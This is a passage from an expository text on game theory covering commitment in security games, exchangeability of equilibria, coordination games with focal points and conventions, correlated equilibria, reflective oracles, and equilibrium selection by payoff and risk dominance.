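| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The row player always does better with a than with b, so the only equilibrium is (a, c), in which each player gets 1. Suppose instead that the row player commits publicly to tossing a fair coin between a and b. The column player then expects 1/2 from either column, and if she chooses d, the row player expects 5/2. The usual theory assumes that she breaks ties in favour of the player who commits, because a tiny change in the announced probabilities can usually make her strictly prefer that choice.

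In security games, the best commitment is always an equilibrium strategy if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Suppose the defender commits to a coverage that lets the attacker expect more than the lowest possible amount, and call the attacker's best targets under that coverage the tempting ones. The defender could start from a coverage that holds the attacker to the lowest amount, then remove just enough protection from the tempting targets to make them slightly better for the attacker than all the others. The attacker would still strike a tempting target, but each would have more protection than under the original commitment. The defender would be better off, so the original commitment was not the best.

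Police at Los Angeles airport used a program called ARMOR to place checkpoints and dog patrols. Its designers assumed that attackers watch the patrols before striking. Each patrol covers a single target, so the condition holds, and the defender can use the best commitment without knowing whether anyone is watching. If nobody is, the commitment is still an equilibrium strategy, and by exchangeability it forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a game in which the attacker sees the guards' probabilities only with some given chance. Whatever that chance is, a best commitment that is also an equilibrium strategy of the original game is part of an equilibrium of this one.

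The condition fails for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours. In the following game, the defender has one guard, who must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Each cell gives the payoff if the target is guarded, then the payoff if it is not.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10, 9 | −2, −3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Attacker | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

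The attacker never wants to strike target 3 or 4, so if the players move without seeing each other's choices, the guard always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who can commit does better by covering targets 1 and 2 only half the time. Each of them then gives the attacker an expected payoff of 7/2, the attacker breaks the tie by striking target 1, and the defender's expected payoff is 19/2.

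If the defender instead has two guards who can each cover any single target, the condition holds again. The defender's equilibrium strategies always cover target 2, cover target 1 with probability at least 2/3, and may place any remaining protection anywhere. The attacker strikes target 2. The best commitments are the equilibrium strategies that cover target 1 with probability exactly 2/3, which is just low enough that an attacker who observes the commitment will strike target 1 instead.

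Korzhyk and colleagues also tested how often the best commitment is not an equilibrium strategy, using 1,000 random games with ten targets for each setting. When guards had to cover two or three targets together, this happened in fewer than 6% of games. With enough possible groups of targets, it happened in none of them.

### Several attacks and several kinds of attacker

The results change if the attacker can strike more than one target at once. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one guard and two attacks. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked while unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker gets 3 for striking target 1 unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, and 2 or 0 for each of the others. The best commitment guards target 1 with probability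 2/3 to deter an attack there, and the defender loses 5 on average. In the only equilibrium, the guard never covers target 1, because guarding it reduces the loss from an attack by only 1. The attacker always strikes target 1 and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. In the random games with two or three attacks, the best commitment was often not an equilibrium strategy.

The equilibria remain exchangeable if each guard covers a single target, but this needs a different proof. An attacker with two attacks will strike a clearly best target with probability 1, and rescaling the probabilities would change that value. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) proved a more general result in *Catcher-Evader Games*. In these games, a catcher and one or more evaders spread limited resources over a set of sites. The catcher gains from meeting evaders at a site, and the evaders lose from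 it. Either side may also have costs or benefits from being at a site, whether or not the other is there. The evaders can represent the possible types of a single attacker whose type the defender doesn't know.

The framework also covers exams, in which a tester picks questions and a student memorises some of the answers. The tester is the evader here, but Li and colleagues swap the roles by treating the tester as choosing which questions to leave out. Another possible use is competition between an established company and a newcomer looking for markets where it won't meet its rival.

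The proof compares two equilibria. In each, the catcher has a cut-off, filling sites that bring a higher return per unit of resource and leaving empty those that bring a lower one. If the catcher puts less at some site in the second equilibrium than in the first, while the evaders together put more there, the site's return to the catcher has risen, so the cut-off must have risen too. If the catcher puts more at a site while the evaders put less there, the cut-off must have fallen. Li and colleagues show that if both sides' amounts change at any one site, both situations must occur somewhere, so the cut-off would have to both rise and fall, which is impossible. At every site, then, either the catcher's amount or the evaders' total is the same in all equilibria. The catcher's strategy from one equilibrium therefore forms an equilibrium with the evaders' strategies from another.

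In this wider family, the best strategy to commit to is generally not an equilibrium strategy, and finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game. Li and colleagues' method for finding an equilibrium needed few rounds in their experiments, but they could not prove that it is always fast.

### Changes to payoffs that preserve equilibria

Exchangeability depends only on which profiles are equilibria, and this depends only on the players' best replies. If a change to the payoffs leaves all best replies as they were, it can't create or destroy exchangeability. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) give two examples for payoffs in dollars. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 5 leaves the best replies unchanged. So does paying player 1 an extra 10 dollars whenever player 2 plays a particular action, because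 player 1 gets the bonus regardless of player 1's own choice. A *positive affine transformation* combines both kinds of change:

new payoff of player i = αᵢ × old payoff of player i + kᵢ,

where αᵢ is positive and kᵢ may depend on the other players' actions but not on player i's own.

In the zero-sum pennies game with the option of sitting out, suppose the row player gets a bonus of 10 whenever the column player sits out. The equilibrium strategies don't change, so the equilibria are still exchangeable. But the row player's equilibrium payoff can now be anything from 0 to 10, depending on how often the column player sits out. A positive affine transformation like this one preserves exchangeability, but not necessarily payoff-equivalence.

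Tewolde and Conitzer considered every rule that replaces each payoff with some function of that payoff, where the function may differ for each player and each cell. They proved that positive affine transformations are the only such rules that preserve the equilibria of every game. They are also the only ones that preserve every player's best replies. Tewolde (2021) points out that going further requires using special features of the game or another notion of transformation.

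The proof for security games goes further because it turns the game into its zero-sum partner by multiplying the defender's payoffs by a different factor for each target, which can change the equilibria. In the example with the port and the station, it changed the probability of an attack on the port from 1/5 to 1/3. The equilibria remain exchangeable because the way each attack strategy is converted doesn't depend on the guard's strategy. Recombining two equilibria and then converting the attack strategy therefore gives the same profile as converting first and then recombining.

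### Other games close to zero-sum

Several classes of two-player games keep some or all of the properties of zero-sum games. A game is *strictly competitive* if, whenever both players change their mixed strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) noted that some authors treated this class as much wider than zero-sum games, while others, including Robert Aumann, asserted without proof that it was essentially the same. They proved Aumann's claim by showing that in every strictly competitive game, multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant gives the negatives of the other player's payoffs. Such games keep all the zero-sum properties: the equilibria are exchangeable and payoff-equivalent, and every equilibrium strategy guarantees its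 player the equilibrium payoff.

One of their proofs compares two tables, one of the row player's payoffs and one of the column player's with the sign reversed, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The highest entries must be in the same cells in both tables, and so must the lowest. Suppose the tables differ elsewhere, and take a cell where the difference is largest. By mixing between the actions that lead to a highest and a lowest cell, the players can match that cell's entry in the first table. Under strict competition, they must also match it in the second, so the average difference over the mixture must equal the largest difference. But the mixture gives some weight to the highest cell, where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller. The tables are therefore identical. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) extends the result to games with more general convex sets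 of strategies.

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial defined a wider class, the *strategically zero-sum* games. A game is in this class if one can multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number so that the payoffs in every cell add up to a number that depends only on the row plus a number that depends only on the column. Subtracting the column's number from the row player's rescaled payoffs, and the row's number from the column player's, gives a zero-sum game with the same best replies, so the equilibria are exchangeable. But their payoffs may differ, and an equilibrium strategy may not guarantee the equilibrium payoff. Both happen in the pennies game with the bonus.

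Moulin and Vial (1978) showed in *Strategically zero-sum games* that a game is strategically zero-sum exactly when the players can't improve on a completely mixed equilibrium (one that uses every action) through any of a broad range of ways to correlate their choices. The battle of the sexes is not strategically zero-sum, because both players do better by coordinating on a shared coin flip than by playing their mixed equilibrium.

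Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the security game with three targets isn't in Moulin and Vial's class either. Suppose we multiply the defender's payoffs by u and the attacker's by v. The two payoffs then sum to u, 2u and 3u in the cells where the guard is at the target that the attacker strikes, and to v in all other cells. If each sum were a number for its row plus a number for its column, targets 1 and 2 would require u + 2u = 2v, and targets 2 and 3 would require 2u + 3u = 2v. These can't both hold if u is positive. Membership in Moulin and Vial's class therefore can't explain why security games in general are exchangeable.

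A game is *unilaterally competitive* if a player's change of strategy leaves that player no worse off if and only if it leaves every other player no better off. Amoz Kats and Jacques-François Thisse introduced the class in 1992. De Wolf (1999), in *Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games*, gives short proofs that the equilibria of these games are exchangeable and payoff-equivalent, even with more than two players, and that equilibrium strategies are max-min strategies. Security games need not belong to this class. For example, both players may gain if the attacker switches from a well-guarded target that matters greatly to the defender to an unguarded one that matters little.

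In Aumann's *almost strictly competitive* games, from 1961, all equilibria give the same payoffs but are not always exchangeable. A *twisted equilibrium* is a profile in which neither player can lower the other's payoff by changing strategy. A game is almost strictly competitive if some profile is both an equilibrium and a twisted equilibrium, and the two kinds of equilibrium have the same set of payoffs. Raychaudhuri (1994), in *Essays on Game Theory and its Application to Social Discrimination and Segregation*, explains that each player then has at least one "good" strategy, which guarantees the equilibrium payoff whatever the other player does. Any two good strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium, but combining other strategies from different equilibria may not produce one.

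Raychaudhuri also studied a slightly wider class, in which every equilibrium payoff must be a twisted equilibrium payoff, but a twisted equilibrium payoff need not be an equilibrium payoff. This class includes the earlier game in which both players get 0 if they choose b and β, and 1 otherwise. The good strategies in that game are a and α, each of which guarantees 1. The strategies b and β are each part of an equilibrium, but they don't form one together.

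## A pure coordination game: why choosing an equilibrium strategy is not enough

Equilibria are exchangeable in zero-sum games, where the players want opposite things, but they may not be when the players want exactly the same thing, as the third example in Nash's article shows. In that game, both players get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they don't.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
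| b | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in much the same position. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and otherwise they crash.

### Three equilibria that don't fit together

Let q be the probability that the column player chooses α. The row player then expects q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10 from a, and (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q from b. So a is better if q > 1/2, b is better if q < 1/2, and they are equally good if q = 1/2. The column player faces the same calculation. The game therefore has three equilibria: (a, α), (b, β), and the profile in which both players toss a fair coin. Each player gets 1 at (a, α) and at (b, β). If both toss coins, their choices match half the time, so each expects 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−10) = −4.5.

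Each player has three equilibrium strategies, so six profiles combine strategies from different equilibria. In (a, β) and (b, α), both players get −10. In the other four, one player chooses a definite action and the other tosses a coin. Both players then expect −4.5, and the one tossing the coin would do better by matching the other's action. None of the six profiles is an equilibrium, and Nash labelled the game unsolvable.

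Nash also noted that the coin toss is a max-min strategy. It earns −4.5 on average whatever the other player does, while a or b might earn −10. But two players who both toss coins expect 5.5 less than they would get by matching.

### What rational players can believe

Rationality alone doesn't bring the players to the same equilibrium. To see what it does imply, van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, considers a theory that everyone knows and that may recommend several actions to each player. Each recommended action must be a best reply to some belief that gives weight only to actions the theory recommends to the other players. The largest sets of actions that meet this requirement are the *rationalizable* actions, a concept Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in 1984. One can find them by deleting every action that is not a best reply to any belief, then repeating this with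 the remaining actions until no more can be deleted.

In some games, this leaves a single profile. In the example that Korzhyk and colleagues used to illustrate public commitment, the row player always earns more from a than from b. Once b is deleted, the column player expects a, and the only best reply is c. In Nash's third example, no strategy can be deleted. The row player may choose a because they expect the column player to choose α, which they expect because they think the column player expects a, and so on without end. Meanwhile, the column player may choose β through the same kind of endless reasoning about (b, β). Both players then get −10, even though neither made a logical mistake.

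According to Hu and Kaneko's *Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability* (2012), the two theories differ because Nash's requires a player's action to be a best reply to all of their predictions about the other player's choice, while rationalizability requires it to be a best reply to at least one. The row player has no action that is a best reply to both α and β, so Nash's requirement can't be met if they consider both possible. Both a with α and b with β satisfy it.

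Hu and Kaneko take this to show that unsolvable games need a further principle, such as symmetry or Pareto optimality, not that Nash's theory is defective. Pareto optimality rules out an outcome if another is better for someone and worse for no one. In this game, it excludes the coin tosses but leaves both (a, α) and (b, β), while symmetry leaves only the coin tosses.

### What players would need to know

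Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) gives conditions on what players know that are enough to produce an equilibrium. The simplest is that each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their choices then form an equilibrium by definition, even if the players are badly mistaken about everything else. In one example, Rowena and Colin each get 2 if they choose C and c, 1 if they choose D and d, and 0 otherwise. Rowena knows that Colin will choose d, and Colin knows that Rowena will choose D, so they end up at the worse of the two pure equilibria. Yet Rowena thinks there is a 50% chance that Colin is irrational and would choose d even though c would earn him more on average.

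Players rarely know each other's actions in advance, so Aumann and Brandenburger also consider *conjectures*, the probabilities that a player assigns to what the others will do. They prove that two players' conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures. Suppose that Colin thinks Rowena might choose some action. He knows her payoffs and her conjecture about him, and he knows that she is rational, so that action must be a best reply to her conjecture. By the same reasoning, every action that Rowena thinks Colin might choose is a best reply to his conjecture. Each conjecture, read as a mixed strategy, is therefore a best reply to the other.

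In Nash's third example, suppose the row player is sure of α and the column player is sure of b. If the column player learned of the row player's conjecture, he would realise that a rational row player would choose a, and he would have to give up his own. So this kind of clash can occur only if at least one player doesn't know what the other expects. But knowing each other's conjectures doesn't guarantee a match. If both players think the other's two actions are equally likely, and both know this, their conjectures form the coin-toss equilibrium. Every action is then a best reply, so they may still choose a and β.

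With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. Two players may disagree about what a third will do, and Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which conditions like those for two players do not guarantee an equilibrium even though everyone agrees. Their theorem for larger groups still requires everyone to know the payoffs and to know that all are rational. It also requires a *common prior*, which means that the players' probabilities can differ only if their information differs. The conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck.

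### Large populations and rational predictions

One of the two interpretations of equilibrium in Nash's thesis is "mass action", in which large populations, one for each position in the game, play it many times through random encounters. People need not understand the game. They learn from experience which actions work best and use those. If average behaviour settles down, it must be an equilibrium, because otherwise some people would still be using an inferior action.

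Jörgen Weibull, a speaker at the seminar by Kuhn and colleagues, discussed models of this process. In one of them, the replicator dynamics, the share of people who use an action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in their population. Let x be the share of the row population that chooses a, and y the share of the column population that chooses α. In Nash's third example, x then changes at the rate x(1 − x)(22y − 11), and y at the rate y(1 − y)(22x − 11). If both populations use both actions at the start, everyone ends up at (a, α) when x + y starts above 1 and at (b, β) when it starts below 1. The populations approach the coin-toss equilibrium only if x + y is exactly 1, and even a tiny change in that sum sends them to one of the other equilibria.

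History therefore determines which equilibrium people play, and a newcomer only has to notice what others already do. Exchangeability doesn't matter much, and Nash wrote that solutions have "no great significance" in this interpretation.

Nash also interpreted an equilibrium as the rational prediction for a game played only once, which led him to define "solution" in terms of exchangeability. In his third example, predicting that everyone will choose an equilibrium strategy doesn't help the row player decide between a and b. The prediction would help only if the game had a single equilibrium or exchangeable ones.

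### A theory that may not use names

Suppose a theory of rational play may use the payoffs but not the names of the actions. If we swap the names a and b, and also α and β, the payoff table of Nash's third example stays the same. If the theory gives a the probability p in the original game, it must give b the probability p in the relabelled game. Since the tables are identical, it must also give the same answer for both games, so p = 1 − p. The theory can therefore only recommend that each player toss a fair coin. This is the worst of the three equilibria, with an expected payoff of −4.5 for each player instead of the 1 they get in the other two.

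Nash proved that there is always an equilibrium that a theory like this can recommend. He called a profile symmetric if every relabelling that preserves the game's payoffs leaves it unchanged, and his Theorem 2 states that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. The proof uses a rule that shifts probability towards actions that would earn more than the player's current strategy. The equilibria are exactly the profiles that the rule doesn't change. Since the rule depends only on payoffs, it turns symmetric profiles into symmetric profiles, so by a fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one of them unchanged.

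The theory does even worse in a matching game with more actions. If each player has n actions and the payoffs are still 1 and −10, players who choose at random match with probability 1/n, so each has an expected payoff of 11/n − 10. With ten actions, that is −8.9. Ranking the equilibria by payoff or risk doesn't help, because all the pure equilibria are equal in both.

### Labels and focal points

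Real players do see the names. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that people can often coordinate without communicating because one option stands out as a *focal point*. He asked an informal sample of people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they and an unseen partner gave the same answer, and 36 of 42 named heads. When he asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with nothing arranged, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon.

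Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the idea in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They asked 88 people simply to answer several questions, and another 90 to try to give the same answers as an unknown partner.

| Question | Most common answer when just picking | Most common answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads, 76% | Heads, 87% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% |
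| A colour | Blue, 39% | Red, 59% |
| A flower | Rose, 35% | Rose, 67% |

People who wanted to match seem to have looked for an answer that a partner with the same problem would also find, rather than just giving the answer that would otherwise have been most popular. Many moved from blue to red, and from a scatter of numbers to 1.

This level of agreement would still not be enough in Nash's third example. If two players match with probability m, each has an expected payoff of 11m − 10, so they need to match at least 10 times in 11 to avoid losing on average. Two people who each choose heads with probability 0.87 match only about 77% of the time, so each expects about −1.5. To break even, each would have to choose heads just over 95% of the time. People might choose more carefully, though, if they stood to lose so much from a mismatch.

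Focal points also seem to depend on the players having equal stakes. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich had pairs of people choose between X and Y, and neither person got anything if their choices differed. When both got $5 for any match, 76% chose X, so a random pair would match 64% of the time. In another version, one player got $5 for matching on X and $5.10 for matching on Y, and the other got the reverse. In the first role 78% chose X, but in the second only 28% did. Most people chose the option that paid their partner ten cents more, and the expected rate of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% they would get by tossing coins. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the option that paid themselves more, and the expected rate was still below 50%.

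### Convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used coordination games to explain social conventions. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. The residents came to expect the original caller to call back while the other person waited, though the opposite rule would have worked just as well. For Lewis, a regularity like this is a convention if people conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do.

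According to Lewis, precedent is an important source of such expectations. What people did last time stands out, even if they did it by chance. Two people who play Nash's third example repeatedly can each choose by coin toss until their actions match, then keep playing those actions. On average, they will mismatch once. Precedent also has strong effects in experiments with larger groups. But it can't help strangers who play once and have no earlier case to refer to.

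### Whether salience is a reason to act

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in *Rationality and Salience* (1989) that a rational player has no reason to choose an option merely because it stands out. Heads is the better choice only for a player who expects their partner to choose it, and the partner has a reason to choose it only if they expect the same of the player. Both may notice that heads stands out, and know that the other has noticed, without either having a reason to choose it. If each instead expected the other to choose tails, tails would be the better choice for both.

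One reply is that some people choose the salient option without much thought. Anyone who believes this about their partner has an ordinary reason to choose it too, and so does anyone who expects their partner to reason this way. On this account, salience is evidence about what people tend to do. The account probably explains a good deal of real behaviour, but it doesn't answer Gilbert's point about perfectly rational players who know they are both perfectly rational.

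Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed a different reply, *team reasoning*. A player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what my partner will do?". The player finds the rule that would be best for both if both followed it, and does their part.

Suppose two people must pick the same block from a set of one red and nine blue blocks, and have no shared way to tell the blue ones apart. If both pick red, they are sure to match. If both pick a blue one at random, they match only one time in nine. Ordinary best-reply reasoning doesn't rule out blue, because someone who expects their partner to pick blue does best to pick blue too, but team reasoning does, because "pick red" is the better rule for the pair.

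Team reasoning works less well for heads and tails. "Both choose heads" and "both choose tails" would each give a match, so the players need some further reason to prefer one. They might adopt a rule such as "choose whichever comes to mind first", but this works only if the same side comes to mind for both. Team reasoning also leaves open why an individual should think as a member of a team, and what to do if the partner might not.

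The experimental evidence for team reasoning is mixed. In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden reported one experiment that favoured team reasoning and another that favoured the explanation based on what people tend to choose without thinking. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context. The experiment with X and Y is hard to explain with team reasoning, since a pair who thought as a team could have ignored the ten cents and continued to choose X.

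### A shared signal

Two players who can both see a traffic light don't need to reason about salience. They can use it to play a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a list of actions, one for each player, with probabilities that everyone knows, and each player sees only their own action. This is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by choosing a different action when the others follow theirs. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the device draws each player's action independently.

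In Nash's third example, suppose that the device recommends each action half the time, and that its two recommendations match with probability m. A player who obeys expects 11m − 10, and a player who does the opposite expects 11(1 − m) − 10, so obeying is best whenever m is at least 1/2. At m = 1/2, the recommendations are no better than separate coin tosses, and each player expects −4.5. Any higher m improves on this, so even an unreliable signal can help. At m = 1, both players always get the same advice and each gets 1.

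A signal helps only if the players interpret it the same way. If they see a shared coin land heads, but one takes this to mean α and the other β, they get −10. Choosing what the signal should mean is another coordination game, in which "heads means the first action" and "heads means the second action" are equally good. A device that names the actions avoids this problem, but then the players are relying on names again.

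Aumann later argued that rational players will behave as in a correlated equilibrium even without an actual device. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that this claim depends on the controversial assumption of a common prior. Nash's third example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose both players are certain they will match, whatever information they receive. If their beliefs come from a common prior, that prior must assign probability 0 to a mismatch. Without a common prior, one player can be certain of (a, α) and the other of (b, β), so they can mismatch even though both act rationally on their beliefs.

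### A shared oracle

If two players each try to predict the other by simulating how they think, and each simulation includes the other, neither will ever finish. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid this problem with an imaginary device, the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. Without random answers, some programs would create contradictions, such as one that asks the oracle what it is about to do and then does the opposite.

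An agent with two actions asks the oracle which one has the higher expected payoff and follows the answer. In Nash's third example, the row agent is in effect asking whether the column agent will choose α with probability above 1/2, and the column agent is asking the same about the row agent choosing a. The oracle's answers must still be true when the agents act on them, which leaves three possibilities. It can answer "yes" to both questions, answer "no" to both, or answer each at random with equal probabilities. These give (a, α), (b, β) and the coin-toss equilibrium, respectively.

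Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who share a reflective oracle always play an equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium, some oracle leads them to play it. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play, and the theory doesn't favour any particular oracle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to players who learn about each other over an infinitely long game. They describe the oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. They acknowledge that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, but suggest that the assumption might hold, for example, among players with a common culture.

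## Nash's fifth example: rules for picking one equilibrium when interests differ

In Nash's third example, the two pure equilibria are mirror images of each other, so a rule based on payoffs can't choose between them. His fifth example is less symmetric.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

The pure equilibria are (a, α) and (b, β). The row player prefers (b, β) and the column player prefers (a, α), as in the battle of the sexes. If both insist on their favourite, they play (b, α), which gives the row player −4 and the column player −1. If both give in, they play (a, β), and the row player gets −1 and the column player −4.

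### What a mismatch costs

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between their two strategies. If the column player chooses α with probability q, the row player expects 2q − 1 from a and 2 − 6q from b, which are equal at q = 3/8. If the row player chooses a with probability p, the column player expects 3p − 1 from α and 1 − 5p from β, which are equal at p = 1/4. At these probabilities, each player expects −1/4.

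Each player has three equilibrium strategies, and the table gives the expected payoffs for all nine combinations.

| | α | β | Column's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | −1, −4 | −1/4, −7/4 |
| b | −4, −1 | 2, 1 | −1/4, 1/4 |
| Row's mixture | −11/4, −1/4 | 5/4, −1/4 | −1/4, −1/4 |

None of the six recombined profiles is an equilibrium. For instance, if the column player chooses α and the row player uses the mixture, the row player expects −11/4 but could get 1 from a. The players lose relatively little when the row player chooses b against the column player's mixture, but even then the column player expects 1/4 and could get 1 from β.

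### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets more in it. Both pure equilibria payoff-dominate the mixed one. Neither pure equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, because the row player gets more at (b, β) and the column player gets more at (a, α), so payoff dominance can't select between them.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another criterion, *risk dominance*, based on what each player would lose if only that player left an equilibrium. At (a, α), the row player would lose 5 by switching to b, and the column player would lose 6 by switching to β. At (b, β), the losses from switching are 3 and 2. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of losses. Since 5 × 6 = 30 and 3 × 2 = 6, (a, α) risk-dominates (b, β). Nash had used a product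 of gains in 1953 to choose among the equilibria of a bargaining game, and van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten were guided by the wish to keep this property.

The losses determine how confident a player must be in the other's choice before choosing an action. The row player does better with a if the probability of α is above 3/8, and the column player does better with α if the probability of a is above 1/4. Van Damme shows that (a, α) is risk-dominant exactly when these two thresholds add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 5/8. If we picked each player's belief about the other uniformly at random, both would choose their part of (a, α) with probability 5/8 × 3/4 = 15/32, and their part of (b, β) with probability 3/32.

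Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance from four requirements. The comparison between two equilibria must have exactly one result, which may be a tie. The result must be a tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria. The result may depend only on the players' best replies. Raising a player's payoff at one equilibrium must break a tie in that equilibrium's favour.

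To apply these requirements to Nash's fifth example, we first lower the row player's payoff at (a, α) from 1 to −3. The row player now prefers a only if the probability of α is above 3/4, while the column player's threshold is still 1/4. The thresholds are the same in the symmetric game where the players get 1 and 3 at (a, α), 3 and 1 at (b, β), and nothing otherwise. The players prefer different equilibria in that game, so the two equilibria tie, and they must also tie in the altered version of Nash's example. Raising the row player's payoff back to 1 breaks the tie in favour of (a, α).

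Nash wrote that "empirical tests show a tendency toward (a, α)", but gave no details of the tests. Experiments don't always support the theory, though. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, only half of the participants chose the action from an equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

### One solution for every game

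In their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, Harsanyi and Selten tried to select a single equilibrium for every game, using only the game's mathematical structure. Where possible, their method divides a game into parts that can be solved separately. It also removes inferior actions and compares the remaining candidates. For example, if a market can't support every firm considering entry, the method selects the equilibrium in which the firms with the lowest entry costs enter.

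For games with more actions or players, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance through the *tracing procedure*, which describes how players who are unsure which of two equilibria to expect might gradually bring their plans into line. In Nash's fifth example, the row player starts with some probability that the column player will choose α rather than β, and chooses a if that probability is above 3/8. The column player doesn't know this probability and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so initially believes the row player will choose a with probability 5/8. By the same reasoning, the row player initially believes the column player will choose α with probability 3/4.

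The players then gradually replace these starting beliefs with each other's actual plans. At stage t, a player maximises

(1 − t) × payoff against the starting belief + t × payoff against the other player's plan,

where t rises from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the row player's best reply is a and the column player's is α. These plans already form an equilibrium, so neither player changes plans as t rises, and the procedure ends at (a, α).

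Other starting beliefs could lead to plans that don't fit together. Suppose the row player starts by giving α a probability of 1/2, and the column player starts by giving a a probability of 1/10. They would first plan to play a and β. The row player's advantage from a over b is (1 − t) − 3t, which reaches zero at t = 1/4. The column player's advantage from β over α is 1.2(1 − t) − 6t, which reaches zero at t = 1/6. So the column player switches to α first, and the players again reach (a, α). If both players became willing to switch at the same moment, the procedure could lead to more than one equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten dealt with such cases by adding a small penalty for giving any action a probability close to zero.

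In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the solution depends only on the structure of the game, which rules out some plausible reasoning about how the players came to be in it. Suppose the row player turned down a guaranteed payoff of 3/2 to play Nash's fifth example. The column player might infer that the row player was hoping for 2, and choose β. But under the theory, the solution is still (a, α), so the column player should treat the row player's decision to play as a mistake. Van Damme describes a similar conflict in the battle of the sexes and regards both ways of reasoning as coherent.

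Payoff dominance and risk dominance can also conflict. Suppose we change Nash's example by giving the row player a bonus of 3 whenever the column player chooses β, and the column player a bonus of 4 whenever the row player chooses b.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | 2, −4 |
| b | −4, 3 | 5, 5 |

As in the pennies game with a bonus, the best replies and the equilibria don't change, and neither do the products of losses. But (b, β) now payoff-dominates (a, α), while (a, α) is still risk-dominant. Game theorists call a game with this conflict a *stag hunt*, because hunters might all do best by pursuing a stag together, but a hunter whose partners give up would have done better hunting alone for something smaller.

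Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so they would recommend (b, β). Robert Aumann objected that even talking beforehand might not give the players enough confidence to choose it. In the altered game, the row player benefits if the column player chooses β, whether the row player intends to choose a or b. The row player therefore has reason to promise b either way, so the promise is no evidence that they will choose b. The same is true of the column player's promise to choose β. Harsanyi and Selten accepted that free communication might not help, and that payoff dominance would have to be part of the definition of rationality from the start.

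Harsanyi later changed his mind, and in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) he measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. He used these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and took the most likely one as the solution. As van Damme notes, the new theory compares the riskiness of all the equilibria at once instead of in pairs, and no longer uses payoff dominance.

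### Slight uncertainty about the payoffs

Players may end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium even if they have never heard of risk dominance. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) studied *global games*, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error. They proved that, in games with two players and two actions each, players who repeatedly rule out inferior strategies must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors become very small.

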